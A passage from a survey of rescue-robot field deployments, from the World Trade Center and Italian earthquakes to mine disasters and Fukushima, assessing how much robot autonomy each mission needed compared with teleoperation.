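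Two shoebox-sized models, which their manufacturer had designed for inspecting pipes and air ducts, did most of the work. Each weighed 4.5 kilograms and trailed a cable that carried power, the operator's commands and video. The robots routinely went 5 to 20 meters into the rubble. Cameras on poles could see only about 2 meters into a void (an empty space in the debris), and many melted in voids that were still on fire.

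Murphy attributes the reliance on teleoperation to the unexpected complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors and the rescuers' attitudes. Her account also suggests a simpler reason. Neither the shoebox robots nor the larger radio-controlled Solem had an interface through which a computer could control them. Her group had once built one for the shoebox model, but it had broken. An early version of the PackBot could turn itself upright after a fall, and at a fire academy the year before it had run a program that looked for skin color, heat and motion. This software didn't carry over to the newer PackBot, which the federal rescue teams turned down anyway because it was obviously still a prototype. The robots that fitted into the gaps could only be driven with a joystick, so nobody in New York weighed a more autonomous robot against a teleoperated one.

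A second person stood at the mouth of the void and handled the cable. On an average run, this person pulled it about eight times to stop it snagging and another nine times to help the robot climb over an obstacle or to lower the robot deeper.

The Solem was used only once. A crane crew had opened some tunnels and would resume work in 20 minutes, so the team sent in the Solem, which was more than three times as fast as the small robots. Its radio link cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, the link failed completely while the robot was on its way back, with an estimated 9 to 12 meters to go. The team pulled on the safety rope, but it broke, and they never recovered the robot.

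The Solem could not have retraced its path on its own, because it needed to know where it had been and its distance readings were useless on such rough ground. The crews' remedy was to switch to steel cables.

Autonomy that reduced the operator's effort would have helped little here. The average visit to a void lasted under seven minutes, and in one 12-hour shift the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. Rescuers cared more about how quickly a robot could be set up, and several times they walked away from one that wasn't ready. The teams learned to keep the robots switched on, so that a picture arrived within two minutes of someone pointing at a hole.

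Software might have helped more with examining the video. Rescuers on the site watched one video repeatedly and identified one set of human remains. Firefighters in Florida noticed two more when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy doubted that a program could recognize victims by itself, but she thought a program that pointed out areas for a person to examine was promising.

### Mirandola and Amatrice

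In the summer of 2012, the Italian fire corps asked a European research project called NIFTi to inspect two churches in Mirandola, which earthquakes had wrecked about two months before the robots arrived. The fire corps wanted to know which pillars and vaults might fall and what state the tombs and paintings were in. Nobody was looking for survivors by then. *Rescue Robots at Earthquake-Hit Mirandola, Italy* (Kruijff, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2012) reports nine drone flights totaling 42 minutes and five runs by a tracked robot totaling almost two and a half hours.

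The operator drove the tracked robot with a gamepad from a command post. The project was also developing software to let the robot cross gaps, climb stairs and detect victims by itself (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014, *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response*). For Mirandola, the team took only the functions it considered robust, which covered driving, video and 3D mapping. Unlike in New York, the team had a choice, though it does not report trying the other functions on the site.

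The pilot had to stay beside the entrance, and left and right are normally reversed when a drone turns to face its pilot. A small automatic function that prevented this turned out to be crucial. It stored the direction the drone had faced at the start and converted the pilot's commands to match. The team flew its research drone instead of a sturdier one with protection against rain and dust, partly because they had tested the function only on the research drone.

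Both operators were overloaded, even though each had a specialist to help. The ground operator could relax a little whenever the robot stopped to look around, but the drone pilot couldn't, despite the partly automated flight. Kruijff and colleagues think a drone able to hover and turn on the spot would have helped. They conclude that autonomy should reduce the operator's mental load and leave people "operating the world rather than the robot," a phrase they borrow from earlier research. The minimum autonomy probably differs between the two machines because a drone that does nothing crashes, while a tracked robot usually stays where it is.

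People can also misjudge terrain when they rely on another robot's pictures. The team thought, from drone video, that the tracked robot could get from a side aisle of San Francesco church to the top of the nave. When it drove there, the way turned out to be impassable, and the team had to plan another flight.

In 2016, NIFTi's successor, TRADR, went to Amatrice after an earthquake that killed 234 people. The fire brigade needed 3D models of two medieval churches that were too dangerous to enter. *Deployment of Ground and Aerial Robots in Earthquake-Struck Amatrice in Italy*, by Kruijff-Korbayová, Freda and colleagues, describes a ten-hour operation with five robots. At the first church, a drone filmed the side door close up, and the team then decided to send in both tracked robots. One ran for four hours and the other for 30 minutes. According to TRADR's website, the operators could not see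 the robots at any point while driving them, and one robot sometimes filmed the other to help the second robot's operator maneuver in a tight space.

At the second church, the team judged the risk to the ground robots too high and kept them outside. A drone could enter only through a narrow hole in the roof, which its pilot could not see. As the drone entered and left, two others filmed it from outside, and an assistant watched their video and gave the pilot directions. The flight took 25 minutes.

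Better onboard sensing could have done some of the work that two extra drones and an extra person did at Amatrice. A team with enough people can therefore get by with less autonomy, but running five robots took ten researchers, more than most fire departments could spare. The models were good enough for engineers to design steel structures to protect the churches, and no firefighter had to stand under the damaged vaults while the robots measured them. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report that the fire brigade was extremely satisfied, although a member of the brigade co-wrote the paper.

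### A snake robot in Mexico City

Carnegie Mellon took a snake robot to Mexico City after the September 2017 earthquake. The robot was two inches thick and 37 inches long, with 16 joints, a camera and lights in its head, and a cable for power and control. Carnegie Mellon University's *Multi-jointed rescue robot gets first experience In live disaster* (2017) describes the team's four days with the Mexican Red Cross, when they used the robot at one collapsed apartment building. The robot made two passes through the rubble and found nobody.

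No operator could steer 16 joints one by one, so software has to turn a simple command into a coordinated ripple or roll, much as it handles a legged robot's balance. People decided where the robot went and judged what was in the picture.

Matt Travers, who operated the robot, told IEEE Spectrum (2017) that the closest thing the rescuers already had was a camera on a stick, which can't look around a bend. But the rescuers relied mainly on dogs and microphones, because smell and sound travel through concrete much better than light. They asked him for a robot with a microphone and a speaker. Getting to a site was also difficult. Over three days, one Red Cross crew brought out its own listening gear twice and the robot once. Smarter navigation would not have gotten the robot to a site sooner or helped rescuers hear a voice.

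The Biorobotics Lab's later *Research and Education Agenda* says the group "cleared buildings" in Mexico City, although its university's report from the time mentions only one. The difference is small, but it matters because the people who built a robot are often the only ones who write about how it performed.

### Venezuela, 2026

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela within a minute of each other on June 24, 2026. More than 5,000 people died, and La Guaira, on the coast near Caracas, was among the worst-hit areas. *Saving lives during Venezuela’s twin earthquake catastrophe* (Goering, 2026) attributes much of the destruction to "soft-story" buildings. These have a weak lower floor, and when it gives way, the floors above can drop flat onto one another. Such a collapse tends to leave only thin gaps, which suit a snake robot better than a dog or a tracked vehicle.

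The Carnegie Mellon team reached Venezuela largely by luck. After the Mexico City mission, Howie Choset, who directs the lab, had said he wanted a place on a list so that rescuers would think of his robots sooner. Nine years later, the request came from Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that she asked the chatbot Grok who could help, and it gave her an article about the Mexico City mission. She wrote to Choset, and within 24 hours the team and its robots were in Miami waiting for a flight. They worked in La Guaira from June 30 to July 3, starting six days after the earthquakes.

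One team member, Darwin Mick, drove the robot remotely while rescue workers and local people looked at the pictures from its front camera. Stepler describes a robot on a cable that a person controls like a video game. This is direct teleoperation except for the coordination of the joints, as in Mexico City.

The team hasn't explained why it drove the robot by hand, but its earlier fieldwork suggests a reason. The first lesson the Biorobotics Lab lists from that work is that it's hard to know where the robot is in a confined space. A robot that can't tell where it is can hardly plan a route or find its way back. A robot on a cable doesn't need to do either, because people can follow it from outside and pull it back.

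The robots searched several sites and found no survivors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*, establishing that nobody was trapped in a given place helped the rescue crews and reassured families. This matters when crews have far more rubble than they can dig through. Gonzalez said rescuers knew people were missing but not where in the debris to concentrate.

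Still, it is hard to know how reliable a negative search is. People might still have been alive that week. AP's *Venezuelan security guard pulled alive from earthquake basement rubble after 8 days* (2026) reports that rescuers freed the guard from a collapsed basement in La Guaira early on July 2. To rule out a location, someone has to know which parts the camera covered and trust that the people watching the video missed nothing. In New York, experienced rescuers overlooked remains that were in plain view. A robot that recorded its position and marked the areas it had filmed would make a negative search more trustworthy, even if a person still made every driving decision.

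Equipment failures, changing conditions, logistics and language all caused problems. Mick drove and repaired the robot, and a Spanish-speaking colleague dealt with responders and families. Carnegie Mellon University says the mission showed how much depends on logistics, power, communications and transport. It does not specify whether "communications" refers to the robot or the people, but the people seem more likely because the robot was on a cable.

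*Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* (Saltman, Soares and Araujo, 2026) describes a government excavator that sat idle beside a heap of concrete because there was no fuel for it. In Mirandola, too, the generator sometimes ran out of fuel between missions, which shut down the monitors. More onboard decision-making would not solve fuel shortages. To make breakages easier to repair, the lab builds its newer robots from modules so that the team can replace only the broken part.

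The university's account is a news article that leaves out how many sites the team searched, how deep the robots went, how long each run lasted and which parts failed. No technical paper on the mission seems to have appeared yet. One may follow, since the group published a conference paper in 2018 on Mexico City. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on a soft robot that grows into rubble like a vine, cites that earlier work. Until then, Venezuela, the most recent of the five deployments, is the hardest to learn from. In New York, 25 years earlier, one team had the job of keeping records, so run times are known to the second.

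In the same response, the government used drones to map the damage, as Teixeira (2026) reported in early July in *Gobierno nacional despliega drones para evaluar daños en La Guaira*. Spanish rescuers flew a drone with a thermal camera over rubble where a family believed they had heard a trapped child, according to EFE's *Rescatistas despliegan drones y perros para evaluar el rescate de un niño* (2026). A Venezuelan mapping company told Commercial UAV News that its drones had surveyed three bridges from the 1950s so that engineers could check them. Crews were still searching for victims in October, when they used three drones to mark 2,500 points in the debris, according to León (2026) in *Sistema de drones apoya con la búsqueda de víctimas en La Guaira*.

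Some of these drones may have had more autonomy than the snake robots, since software often flies mapping patterns, as it did at Surfside. But none of the reports describes how pilots and software divided the work, so they are not evidence for any level of autonomy. Commercial UAV News concludes that drones "likely saved lives" in Venezuela, but it infers this from what drones usually do in earthquakes and gives no example of a drone finding a survivor.

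### Why these reports cannot rank autonomy levels

A field report can show that an arrangement worked once and under which constraints. If a person with a joystick got a robot 20 meters into the World Trade Center rubble, the minimum autonomy for that task on that day did not include route-finding by the robot. A robot without a cable might have needed more autonomy. One success, as at the chemical plant, does not establish a failure rate.

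The reports can't show how a different level of autonomy would have performed, because nobody can search the same void twice, with the same victims in it, during a disaster. Comparing deployments doesn't help much, because the robots, buildings and tasks all differed. The number of survivors found isn't a useful measure of success here either. The searches in New York, Mexico City and La Guaira all found none, which may only mean that nobody was within reach.

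Failures are also hard to interpret. The Solem was lost under direct teleoperation, but it might have got stuck further in if it had been driving itself. The five deployments are a small sample and leave out other large earthquakes, including those in Turkey in 2023 and Myanmar in 2025, so they don't prove that rescue crews everywhere drive their robots by hand.

### Murphy's human-robot complementarity

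Murphy has seen enough of these missions to look for a pattern across them. She has worked on rescue robots since the mid-1990s, when she won the first US National Science Foundation grant to mention them. "Our initial assumption was that our robots would all be autonomous," she told Donaldson in the interview *Rescue bots* (Uncrewed Systems Technology, 2025). Her fieldwork convinced her that people and robots have to do the job together, which she calls human-robot complementarity.

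By 2004, *Trial by Fire* was already calling full autonomy unrealistic for the time being, because rubble has hazards above and below the robot and the sensors that could detect them were too big to carry. It also called full autonomy undesirable in the near term, because rescuers did not trust it. The paper predicted that crews would use robots much like search dogs. A handler would carry the robot to a void, put it in, study what it found with other specialists, take it out and move on. The paper described releasing hundreds of insect-sized robots to search the rubble on their own as impractical and at odds with the way rescue teams work.

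Part of that argument is now out of date, because laser scanners have become small enough for many tracked robots and drones, though a robot two inches thick still has little room for one. By 2025, Murphy's main reason was that disasters vary too much for anyone to simulate the range of conditions crews keep encountering. This matters more for today's robots than for those of 2004, because engineers now train many controllers in simulation. She is wary of colleagues who have not tried AI in the field but assume it will simply learn what it needs for rescue work.

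Another reason is that rescuers still have to free a survivor after finding them, which Murphy says takes ten hours on average. The sudden release of pressure on a crushed limb can kill, so medics must have the right drugs ready, and engineers have to study the robot's pictures to plan the extraction. A robot that searched alone and returned with only a position on a map would leave them without much of the information they need.

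Her view rests on far more missions than any single report, but on the same kind of evidence. If most of the robots she saw in rubble were teleoperated, she can learn from them where operators struggled, but less about how an autonomous robot would have coped. Carnegie Mellon's practice isn't independent support for her view, because its Biorobotics Lab credits her with virtually all of its grounding in search and rescue, and she now works at the university.

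Complementarity allows for more autonomy than teleoperation does. Murphy compares the ideal relationship to that of a horse and its rider, and wants a robot smart enough to spare the operator "the minutiae of teleoperation." In her example, a snake robot finds its own way into the debris, and the operator can ask it to stop, back up or provide a better view. This is close to supervised autonomy, and the robot would make more decisions than any ground robot did in New York, Italy, Mexico City or La Guaira.

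## Field reports from mine and tunnel collapses

Until at least 2013, crews took ground robots to mines more often than to any other kind of disaster. CRASAR's *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014), a blog post from Murphy's research center, counts 28 disasters since 2001 where crews brought robots, 12 of them in underground mines. At four disasters, three of them in mines, crews had a robot on site but could not use it.

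### Getting a robot into a mine

A robot can enter a collapsed mine through the tunnel the miners used or through a narrow borehole drilled from the surface. The borehole's width limits the robot's size. In 2010, CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* put the minimum width at about 9 inches for a waterproof robot that still works after landing in the mud left by the drill. The hole in Chile was about 3.5 inches wide, and Murphy's group was still looking for something smaller when rescuers found the miners alive.

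A tunnel leaves room for a bigger machine, but the robot may have to drive more than a kilometer in the dark, through water and past abandoned vehicles. Rock also blocks radio. Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher (2018), in *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery*, describe tests of a scout robot called the Gemini-Scout. Its radio reached a little over 500 feet along a straight passage with an uneven floor in a working coal mine, and 1,100 feet in a flatter test mine. With a fiber-optic cable, a crew drove the robot more than 2,600 feet and around corners. Mine robots therefore usually trail a cable, though it can snag or break.

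### Explosion safety

Coal gives off methane, which a spark can ignite. In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must approve electrical machines used where methane may collect, and mining engineers call an approved machine "permissible." A manufacturer can put the electrical parts in a housing strong enough to contain an explosion. It can also make a circuit "intrinsically safe," meaning the circuit carries too little energy to ignite the gas.

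By 2018, the only robot in the country with this approval was MSHA's own V2, an adapted commercial robot with explosion-proof motors. It stands 50 inches tall and weighs over 1,200 pounds. CRASAR's *China and West Virginia* (2010) says that making the robot safe also made it much bigger and heavier. Trevits and colleagues add that it can't enter tight spaces or passages with a low roof, and that its cable breaks easily if it catches on debris or slips under the tracks.

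The explosion-safety rules probably limit what a robot can decide as well as where it can go. A computer that builds a map and plans a route uses far more power than an intrinsically safe circuit normally allows, so it needs a heavy housing. A laser scanner needs a housing with a window, and the bigger batteries that run both have to be safe too. Leaving a decision to the operator therefore saves weight on a robot that works in methane. The V2 carries cameras, gas detectors, night vision, two-way voice and an arm, all for use by a person at the other end of the cable.

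Gas safety can also require an onboard decision. The Gemini-Scout was designed with the permissibility rules in mind but isn't permissible, and engineers changed its software to shut it down in high concentrations of methane. This protects the mine but may strand the robot where rescuers need information. Driving back to clean air would save the robot but keep its motors running in the gas. An operator could not reliably make this decision over a cable that might break.

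CRASAR explains that the small robots used in the 2007 accidents at two American mines, Midas and Crandall Canyon, did not have to be intrinsically safe. Midas was a gold mine, and air tests at Crandall Canyon, a coal mine, had found no significant methane.

### Crandall Canyon, 2007

On August 6, 2007, coal pillars burst inside the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah and cut off six miners. Rescuers dug toward them from inside until August 16, when another burst killed three rescuers. After that, the search continued only through boreholes, according to MSHA's accident report. Crews drilled seven in all, most 8.75 inches wide. They lowered microphones and a rotating camera down the holes, but the camera could only show what was visible from the bottom. MSHA's *Genwal Resources Inc*, a log of the rescue, put the miners' likely location in an area of roughly 475 by 260 feet.

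To see further, the rescuers needed a machine that could go down a borehole and then drive away from it. No such robot existed, so Inuktun Services, a Canadian company, built one from its pipe-inspection parts. Cleaner's *Deep Reconnaissance* (2008) describes a 70-pound crawler with a chassis 8 inches wide, leaving less than half an inch of clearance on each side in the borehole. It had one camera at the front for viewing the descent and another on a folding arm. A second arm held the cable out of the way when the robot reversed.

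A person on the surface controlled everything through the cable. Inuktun's electronics worked only up to 1,500 feet, so PipeEye International, a pipe-inspection company, supplied 6,000 feet of fiber-optic cable and the equipment to send signals through it. The robot had never been used in the field. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy says she normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, but made an exception because only the combination of existing parts was new.

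On the first day, the clutch on the winch failed. The robot fell until its camera jammed in the hole, and the engineer who designed the robot spent the night on repairs. On the next attempt, the robot was 10 feet from the bottom when moving rock squeezed the hole into an oval too narrow for it to pass through. MSHA dates the blocked descent to August 27.

On August 30 the crew lowered the robot 1,587 feet down borehole No. 4. This time it reached the mine floor, landing in front of a small pyramid of mud. About two feet of coal covered the floor, and the robot's tracks were only four inches high. It got at most seven feet from where it landed, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*. Its cameras showed rocks, mud, and wire mesh that had held up the ceiling and now hung to the floor. Then mud fell on the lens, and the groundwater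 flowing past did not wash it off.

The crew left the robot down the hole overnight. By morning the hole had shifted, and after coming up more than 1,500 feet, the robot got stuck 52 feet below the surface. The crew tried to break up the ground above it with a 400-pound chisel but had to abandon the robot.

The robot found no trace of the miners and saw a few feet farther than a camera on a cable could. Most of the problems that stopped it were unrelated to driving. James Milward, PipeEye's senior technician, said he would use a smaller machine next time. Murphy wanted a watertight body and cameras mounted higher, away from the debris.

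Trevits and colleagues describe a later robot designed for this kind of entry, a 27-pound snake robot on tracks. It fits a hole just over four inches wide but was too wide for the hole in Chile. In a test mine, skilled operators from the manufacturer drove it as far as 100 feet from the borehole using only its lights and cameras. It could turn itself upright and raise its front section to look over an obstacle. When MSHA's emergency crew tried it for 30 days, the fiber-optic cable failed where it joined the body.

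### Midas, 2007

At the Midas gold mine in Nevada, Murphy's group used another small Inuktun robot, on loan from the US Navy. In her slides *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy gives Midas as an example of a mission that overloaded its operators, who had to interpret the pictures, carry out the task and work with the rest of the team at the same time.

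Murphy also uses Midas to illustrate how the choice and mounting of sensors affect the operator. A camera near the ground or at an odd angle gives an unnatural view that the operator has to interpret. If interpreting the view was the main difficulty, software that steered around obstacles would not have solved it. A better camera position or a second person watching the screen might have helped more.

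The slides don't describe the run minute by minute, so it's hard to tell which task caused the overload. Murphy's general advice is that autonomy should cover "the entire task, not just the easy part." At Crandall Canyon, which her slides divide into two navigation regions, a program that drove well on the mine floor would have been useless in the borehole.

### Pike River, 2010 and 2011

An explosion at Pike River, a coal mine in New Zealand, left 29 men in the mine on November 19, 2010. The only way in was the drift, a 2.3-kilometer access tunnel. Robots went in through it, but rescuers could not because they didn't know whether the mine was about to explode again. According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, all the underground gas sensors had stopped sending readings, and staff resorted to drawing air up a ventilation shaft with a stomach pump borrowed from an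 ambulance crew.

On November 23, the army sent in a bomb-disposal robot fitted with gas sensors. It failed after 550 meters, probably because of water. The NZ Herald reported that the army had modified the robot for the conditions it expected, and that the robot had coped with dripping water, dust and heat before it passed under a large gush of water. The defense minister told the paper that it was "effectively hit by a waterfall." Families of the missing men were angry that nobody had prepared the robot for that much water.

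The army sent in a second robot the next day. It transmitted pictures and sound as far as 800 meters, then also failed. The Royal Commission gives no cause, though Mills, in *Pike River charged for missing robot*, again blames wet conditions. The army then restored power to the first robot, which drove on to 1,050 meters before it lost power for good. The same day, air samples from a new borehole indicated that something in the mine could ignite the gas, and a few hours later there was a second explosion.

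A third robot, a tunnel inspection vehicle from the Water Corporation in Western Australia, did much better. It was made for wet tunnels and had eight cameras, a gas detector and a microphone, according to International Coal News. On the night of November 25, its operators drove it 1,570 meters, to a loader that one of the two survivors had abandoned. They could drive it no further, so they turned it back after confirming that the air in the drift was normal.

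Direct teleoperation was therefore enough to explore more than a kilometer and a half of tunnel, as long as the machine could withstand the water. The V2 would have been safer in gas, but its maximum range was 3,500 feet (about 1,070 meters), so it could not have come within about 500 meters of the loader. The army robots and the Australian vehicle drew criticism because they were not explosion-safe. The commanders had to choose between a machine that might ignite the gas and one that couldn't reach the area they wanted to see.

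In March 2011, after the rescue had ended, the mine's receivers sent in another Water Corporation vehicle. It recorded 13 hours of video and stopped along the way to take gas and temperature readings (New Zealand Police, *Police release full footage of robot which entered Pike River Mine*, 2017). Price reported in *Roof fall investigations at Pike River* that it had reached the loader and become stuck. A spokesman for the vehicle's owner told Mills that it had snagged its own cable.

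Nine years later, crews recovered a Water Corporation robot 953 meters into the drift, according to RNZ's *Robots from Pike River access tunnel handed to police* (2020). If this was the same vehicle, it had turned around and driven more than 600 meters back toward the entrance when the cable stopped it.

### Which failures autonomy could have prevented

The judgments in this table are inferences, because nobody repeated these runs with a different robot.

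| Failure | Onboard function that might have helped | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crandall Canyon: winch clutch fails | None | A backup brake on the winch |
| Crandall Canyon: moving rock narrows the hole | None | A slimmer robot, or a steel lining in the hole |
| Crandall Canyon: coal lies deeper than the tracks are high | None | Taller tracks or a body that can climb |
| Crandall Canyon: mud covers the lens | None | A wiper, or a camera mounted higher |
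| Crandall Canyon: robot wedges on the way up | None | Pulling it out the same day |
| Midas: operators overloaded | Perhaps help with steering or reading the pictures | A better camera position, a second operator |
| Pike River: water knocks out the first robot | Stopping before heavy water | Waterproofing |
| Pike River: second robot fails at 800 meters | Unclear | Waterproofing, if water was the cause |
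| Pike River: first robot loses power at 1,050 meters | Turning back on low battery, if the battery ran down | Waterproofing, if water had damaged it |
| Pike River: vehicle snags its cable | Sensing the pull on the cable and controlling the slack | A cable arm, or a slower return |

No onboard function would have prevented any of the five failures at Crandall Canyon. Even where a function might have protected a robot, it would not always have advanced the mission. The first Pike River robot could have stopped at the water, but there was only one tunnel, so it had no other route. It would have returned undamaged with pictures of the first 550 meters, and the search would have been no further along. None of the accounts of the two coal mines mentions a robot tipping over, so software that prevents tipping would have made no difference there.

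Managing the cable is the best candidate for autonomy. The cable handlers at the World Trade Center could pull a snagged cable free by hand, but that is rarely practical when the robot is a kilometer away. An operator watching the road through a camera can easily miss a loop of cable behind the robot. A sensor on the reel could stop the vehicle when the tension rose. The software would be simple compared with a route planner. A mechanical arm like the one at Crandall Canyon might reduce the need for this software.

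Retracing their path after losing the link would probably not have saved any of the robots at Crandall Canyon or Pike River, because the army robots had no power to drive and the crawler was stuck in a hole. But the March 2011 vehicle might have escaped if it could have released its cable and driven out alone. Retracing would also suit the V2, whose cable breaks easily.

By then, robots could already drive through a mine on their own. In May 2003, a Carnegie Mellon robot called Groundhog drove 308 meters into an abandoned coal mine with no human guidance and turned back at fallen debris (ENR, *Laser Scans Ghost Mine*, 2003). *A Campaign in Autonomous Mine Mapping* (Baker, Morris and colleagues, 2004) describes eight successful deployments in one mine near Pittsburgh. These results make it more plausible that a robot could have found its way out of the Pike River drift, but they came from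 planned trials in an old mine, without fresh blast damage or a rescue under way.

After the 2006 explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia, rescuers had to stop repeatedly to set up communications and took more than a day to reach the trapped miners, only one of whom survived. William Whittaker, one of Groundhog's developers, said that a robot "might have driven quickly and uneventfully to the trapped miners," according to Carnegie Mellon University. He was right that a robot doesn't have to wait until the air is safe for people. But water, lost power, an abandoned loader and a snagged cable stopped the robots at Pike River, and better navigation would have solved few of these problems.

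A robot that drives itself could avoid the risk of snagging a cable by working without one, but rescuers would get its pictures and gas readings only if it came back. Both army robots stayed in the Pike River drift for years, but the second had sent back pictures and sound from the first 800 meters before it failed. Rescuers would have received none of this if the robot had been exploring on its own and out of contact.

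## Field reports from nuclear and chemical accidents

The concrete in a reactor building blocks radio much as rock does, so most of the robots that entered the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan also trailed cables. Three reactors there melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and radiation kept people out of rooms they urgently needed to see. The record now covers 15 years and includes several robots that never came out. The robot deployment during the 2024 emergency at a German chemical plant was a single success, but the team described it in enough detail to show why direct teleoperation worked.

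### The first robots at Fukushima

Japan developed robots for nuclear accidents after one in 1999, but they could not work when they were needed at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, according to *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012). The plant's operator, TEPCO, began its indoor surveys with two American PackBots, which measured radiation, temperature, humidity and oxygen from April 17, 2011, according to *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* (Asama, 2021). By mid-December, crews had carried out dozens of operations with more than 20 robots. Two robots did not return, but radiation caused no accidents, according to Kawatsuma's slides, *Nuclearized Robotics*. The slides show the PackBots working only on ground floors.

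TEPCO used Quince, a 26-kilogram Japanese robot with four swiveling tracked legs, for the upper floors. Its builders had not designed it for nuclear accidents, so they first tested it against concrete and radiation. Koyanagi's (2012) article on the practical use of disaster robots, *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*, describes radio trials in another Japanese reactor building. The radios worked only when the antennas were in sight of each other. Covering the whole building would have taken hundreds of new antennas, so the team gave Quince a 500-meter cable.

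Radiation was less of an obstacle. The team exposed Quince's electronics to a cobalt source, up to a total dose of 200 sieverts. One laser scanner failed at about 124 sieverts and a small camera began to fail at about 169, but most parts kept working. The results are rough because the team tested only one of each part, but Koyanagi estimates that a typical three-hour mission exposed the robot to less than 0.1 sievert. Radiation in these rooms was therefore no reason to leave computers and mapping sensors off the robot.

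Some of the software also existed. Tohoku University's *Disaster response robot "Quince"* lists add-ons that helped unskilled operators and built 3D maps. At Fukushima, however, the operators drove the robot from the first floor to the fifth using only what they saw on their screen. They had two game pads and views from seven cameras, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* reports that TEPCO's future operators had practiced in a laboratory before the robot was delivered.

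### How Quince was lost

On October 20, 2011, Quince climbed to the fifth floor of the Unit 2 reactor building to inspect the area around the fuel pool. On the way back, its cable snagged on part of the building on the third floor, the cable winder overloaded, and the cable broke. Quince's software was designed to stop every motor within a second of losing contact, to keep the robot from running out of control, but it could not bring the robot back. Kon reports in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that radiation on that floor was too high for workers to retrieve it.

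To return alone, Quince would have had to work out where it was, then find and descend the stairs, possibly dragging a length of dead cable. Its builders chose the simpler remedy of equipping its successors, Quince 2 and Quince 3, with radios as well as cables. While one robot works, the other waits near the operator. If the first loses its cable connection, the operator drives the second close enough to reach it by radio, then drives both robots back through the second robot's cable. That cable has to carry data for both robots, so a program limits the traffic to what they need to return.

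This procedure handles a lost link without either robot making navigation decisions, but it requires a second robot, and the second cable can also snag.

The builders automated the cable winder. fuRo's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, a summary by the institute that helped develop Quince, also lists simpler controls and on-screen warnings among the changes. Similar automation might have helped the vehicle that snagged its cable at Pike River. An automatic winder can manage slack and tension, but it can't detect which pipe the cable has caught on.

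Workers were also exposed to radiation while carrying the robot and changing its batteries. An operator's blog, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*, said crews also had to approach dangerous areas to deploy their machines. Better navigation inside the building would have done little to reduce this exposure. The builders added a carrying handle and made the batteries quicker to change.

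### The debris trucks

At Fukushima in 2011, people drove excavators and dump trucks by remote control to clear about 20,000 cubic meters of outdoor debris. In June 2013, according to Asama, the construction company Kajima announced that it had fully automated the transport of highly radioactive debris from Unit 3. Unmanned trucks carried the debris about a kilometer to the storage site, where unmanned forklifts took over.

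The trucks repeatedly made the same trip over ground that engineers could survey in advance. In terms of NASA's questionnaire, both limits were high because the function was well understood and needed often. Quince had neither advantage, because its missions differed from one another and the crew sent it in partly to find out what the route looked like.

### Inside the containment vessels

The next robots went into the containment vessels, the sealed structures around the reactors. On April 10, 2015, a shape-changing crawler entered the Unit 1 vessel. Fallen objects lay on its planned path, so the operators sent it along another, where its right track caught in a gap between two floor plates. TEPCO's *Development of a technology to investigate inside the Reactor Primary Containment Vessel* (2015) reports that the crew cut its cable three days later.

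A second crawler surveyed the other side and then inspected the first. The inspection showed that the passage ahead was too narrow for either crawler. Software that recognized the gap might have saved the first crawler but would not have gotten it to the end of its route. TEPCO left the second crawler inside too, because a camera the crew needed to retrieve it had degraded, apparently from radiation.

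IRID's *Survey Device (Shape-changing Robot) Deployed to Inspect Interior of Primary Containment Vessel* (2015) still describes the survey as a success. IRID, a Japanese research institute for nuclear decommissioning, says that not forcing a retrieval was standard procedure. The cable had already delivered the pictures and readings, and the team checked that the abandoned machines would not block later surveys. Returning is not part of the minimum when a crew can accept losing the robot and its data arrives live, but it was for Quince, which TEPCO wanted to use again.

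In February 2017, TEPCO sent a five-kilogram robot nicknamed Scorpion into Unit 2 through a pipe about 10 centimeters wide. Another robot had gone ahead to clear deposits from the rail Scorpion would drive along, but cleared only a fifth of the planned area (TEPCO, 2017). Scorpion's left track jammed about three meters from its target, the structure beneath the reactor (World Nuclear News, *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*). The operators cut the cable and left the robot beside the rail. A better route planner would not have helped, because there was only one rail to follow.

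Radiation is a more serious limit inside the containment vessel than in the outer building. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) estimates 210 sieverts per hour from the robot's dosimeter, although noise in the images suggested only 5 to 13. A laser scanner like the one that failed in Quince's test would last about 35 minutes at the higher rate and at least nine hours at the lower ones. The crawlers used in Unit 1 had a camera that could withstand 1,000 sieverts.

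Designers can keep vulnerable electronics out of the robot. *Robots Technology for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Stations* (Arai, 2019) describes arms whose joints run on water pressure. The control equipment stays outside the high-radiation area and connects to the arms through tubes. Springs in the joints let the arms give way when they hit something, so a collision is less likely to cause a malfunction.

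### How much the fuel-debris machines decide

The hardest job at Fukushima is removing the fuel debris, a mixture of melted fuel and reactor parts. The three reactors contain 880 tons of it, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). TEPCO has so far removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds. It retrieved the first piece with a remotely operated telescopic device, described in *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026).

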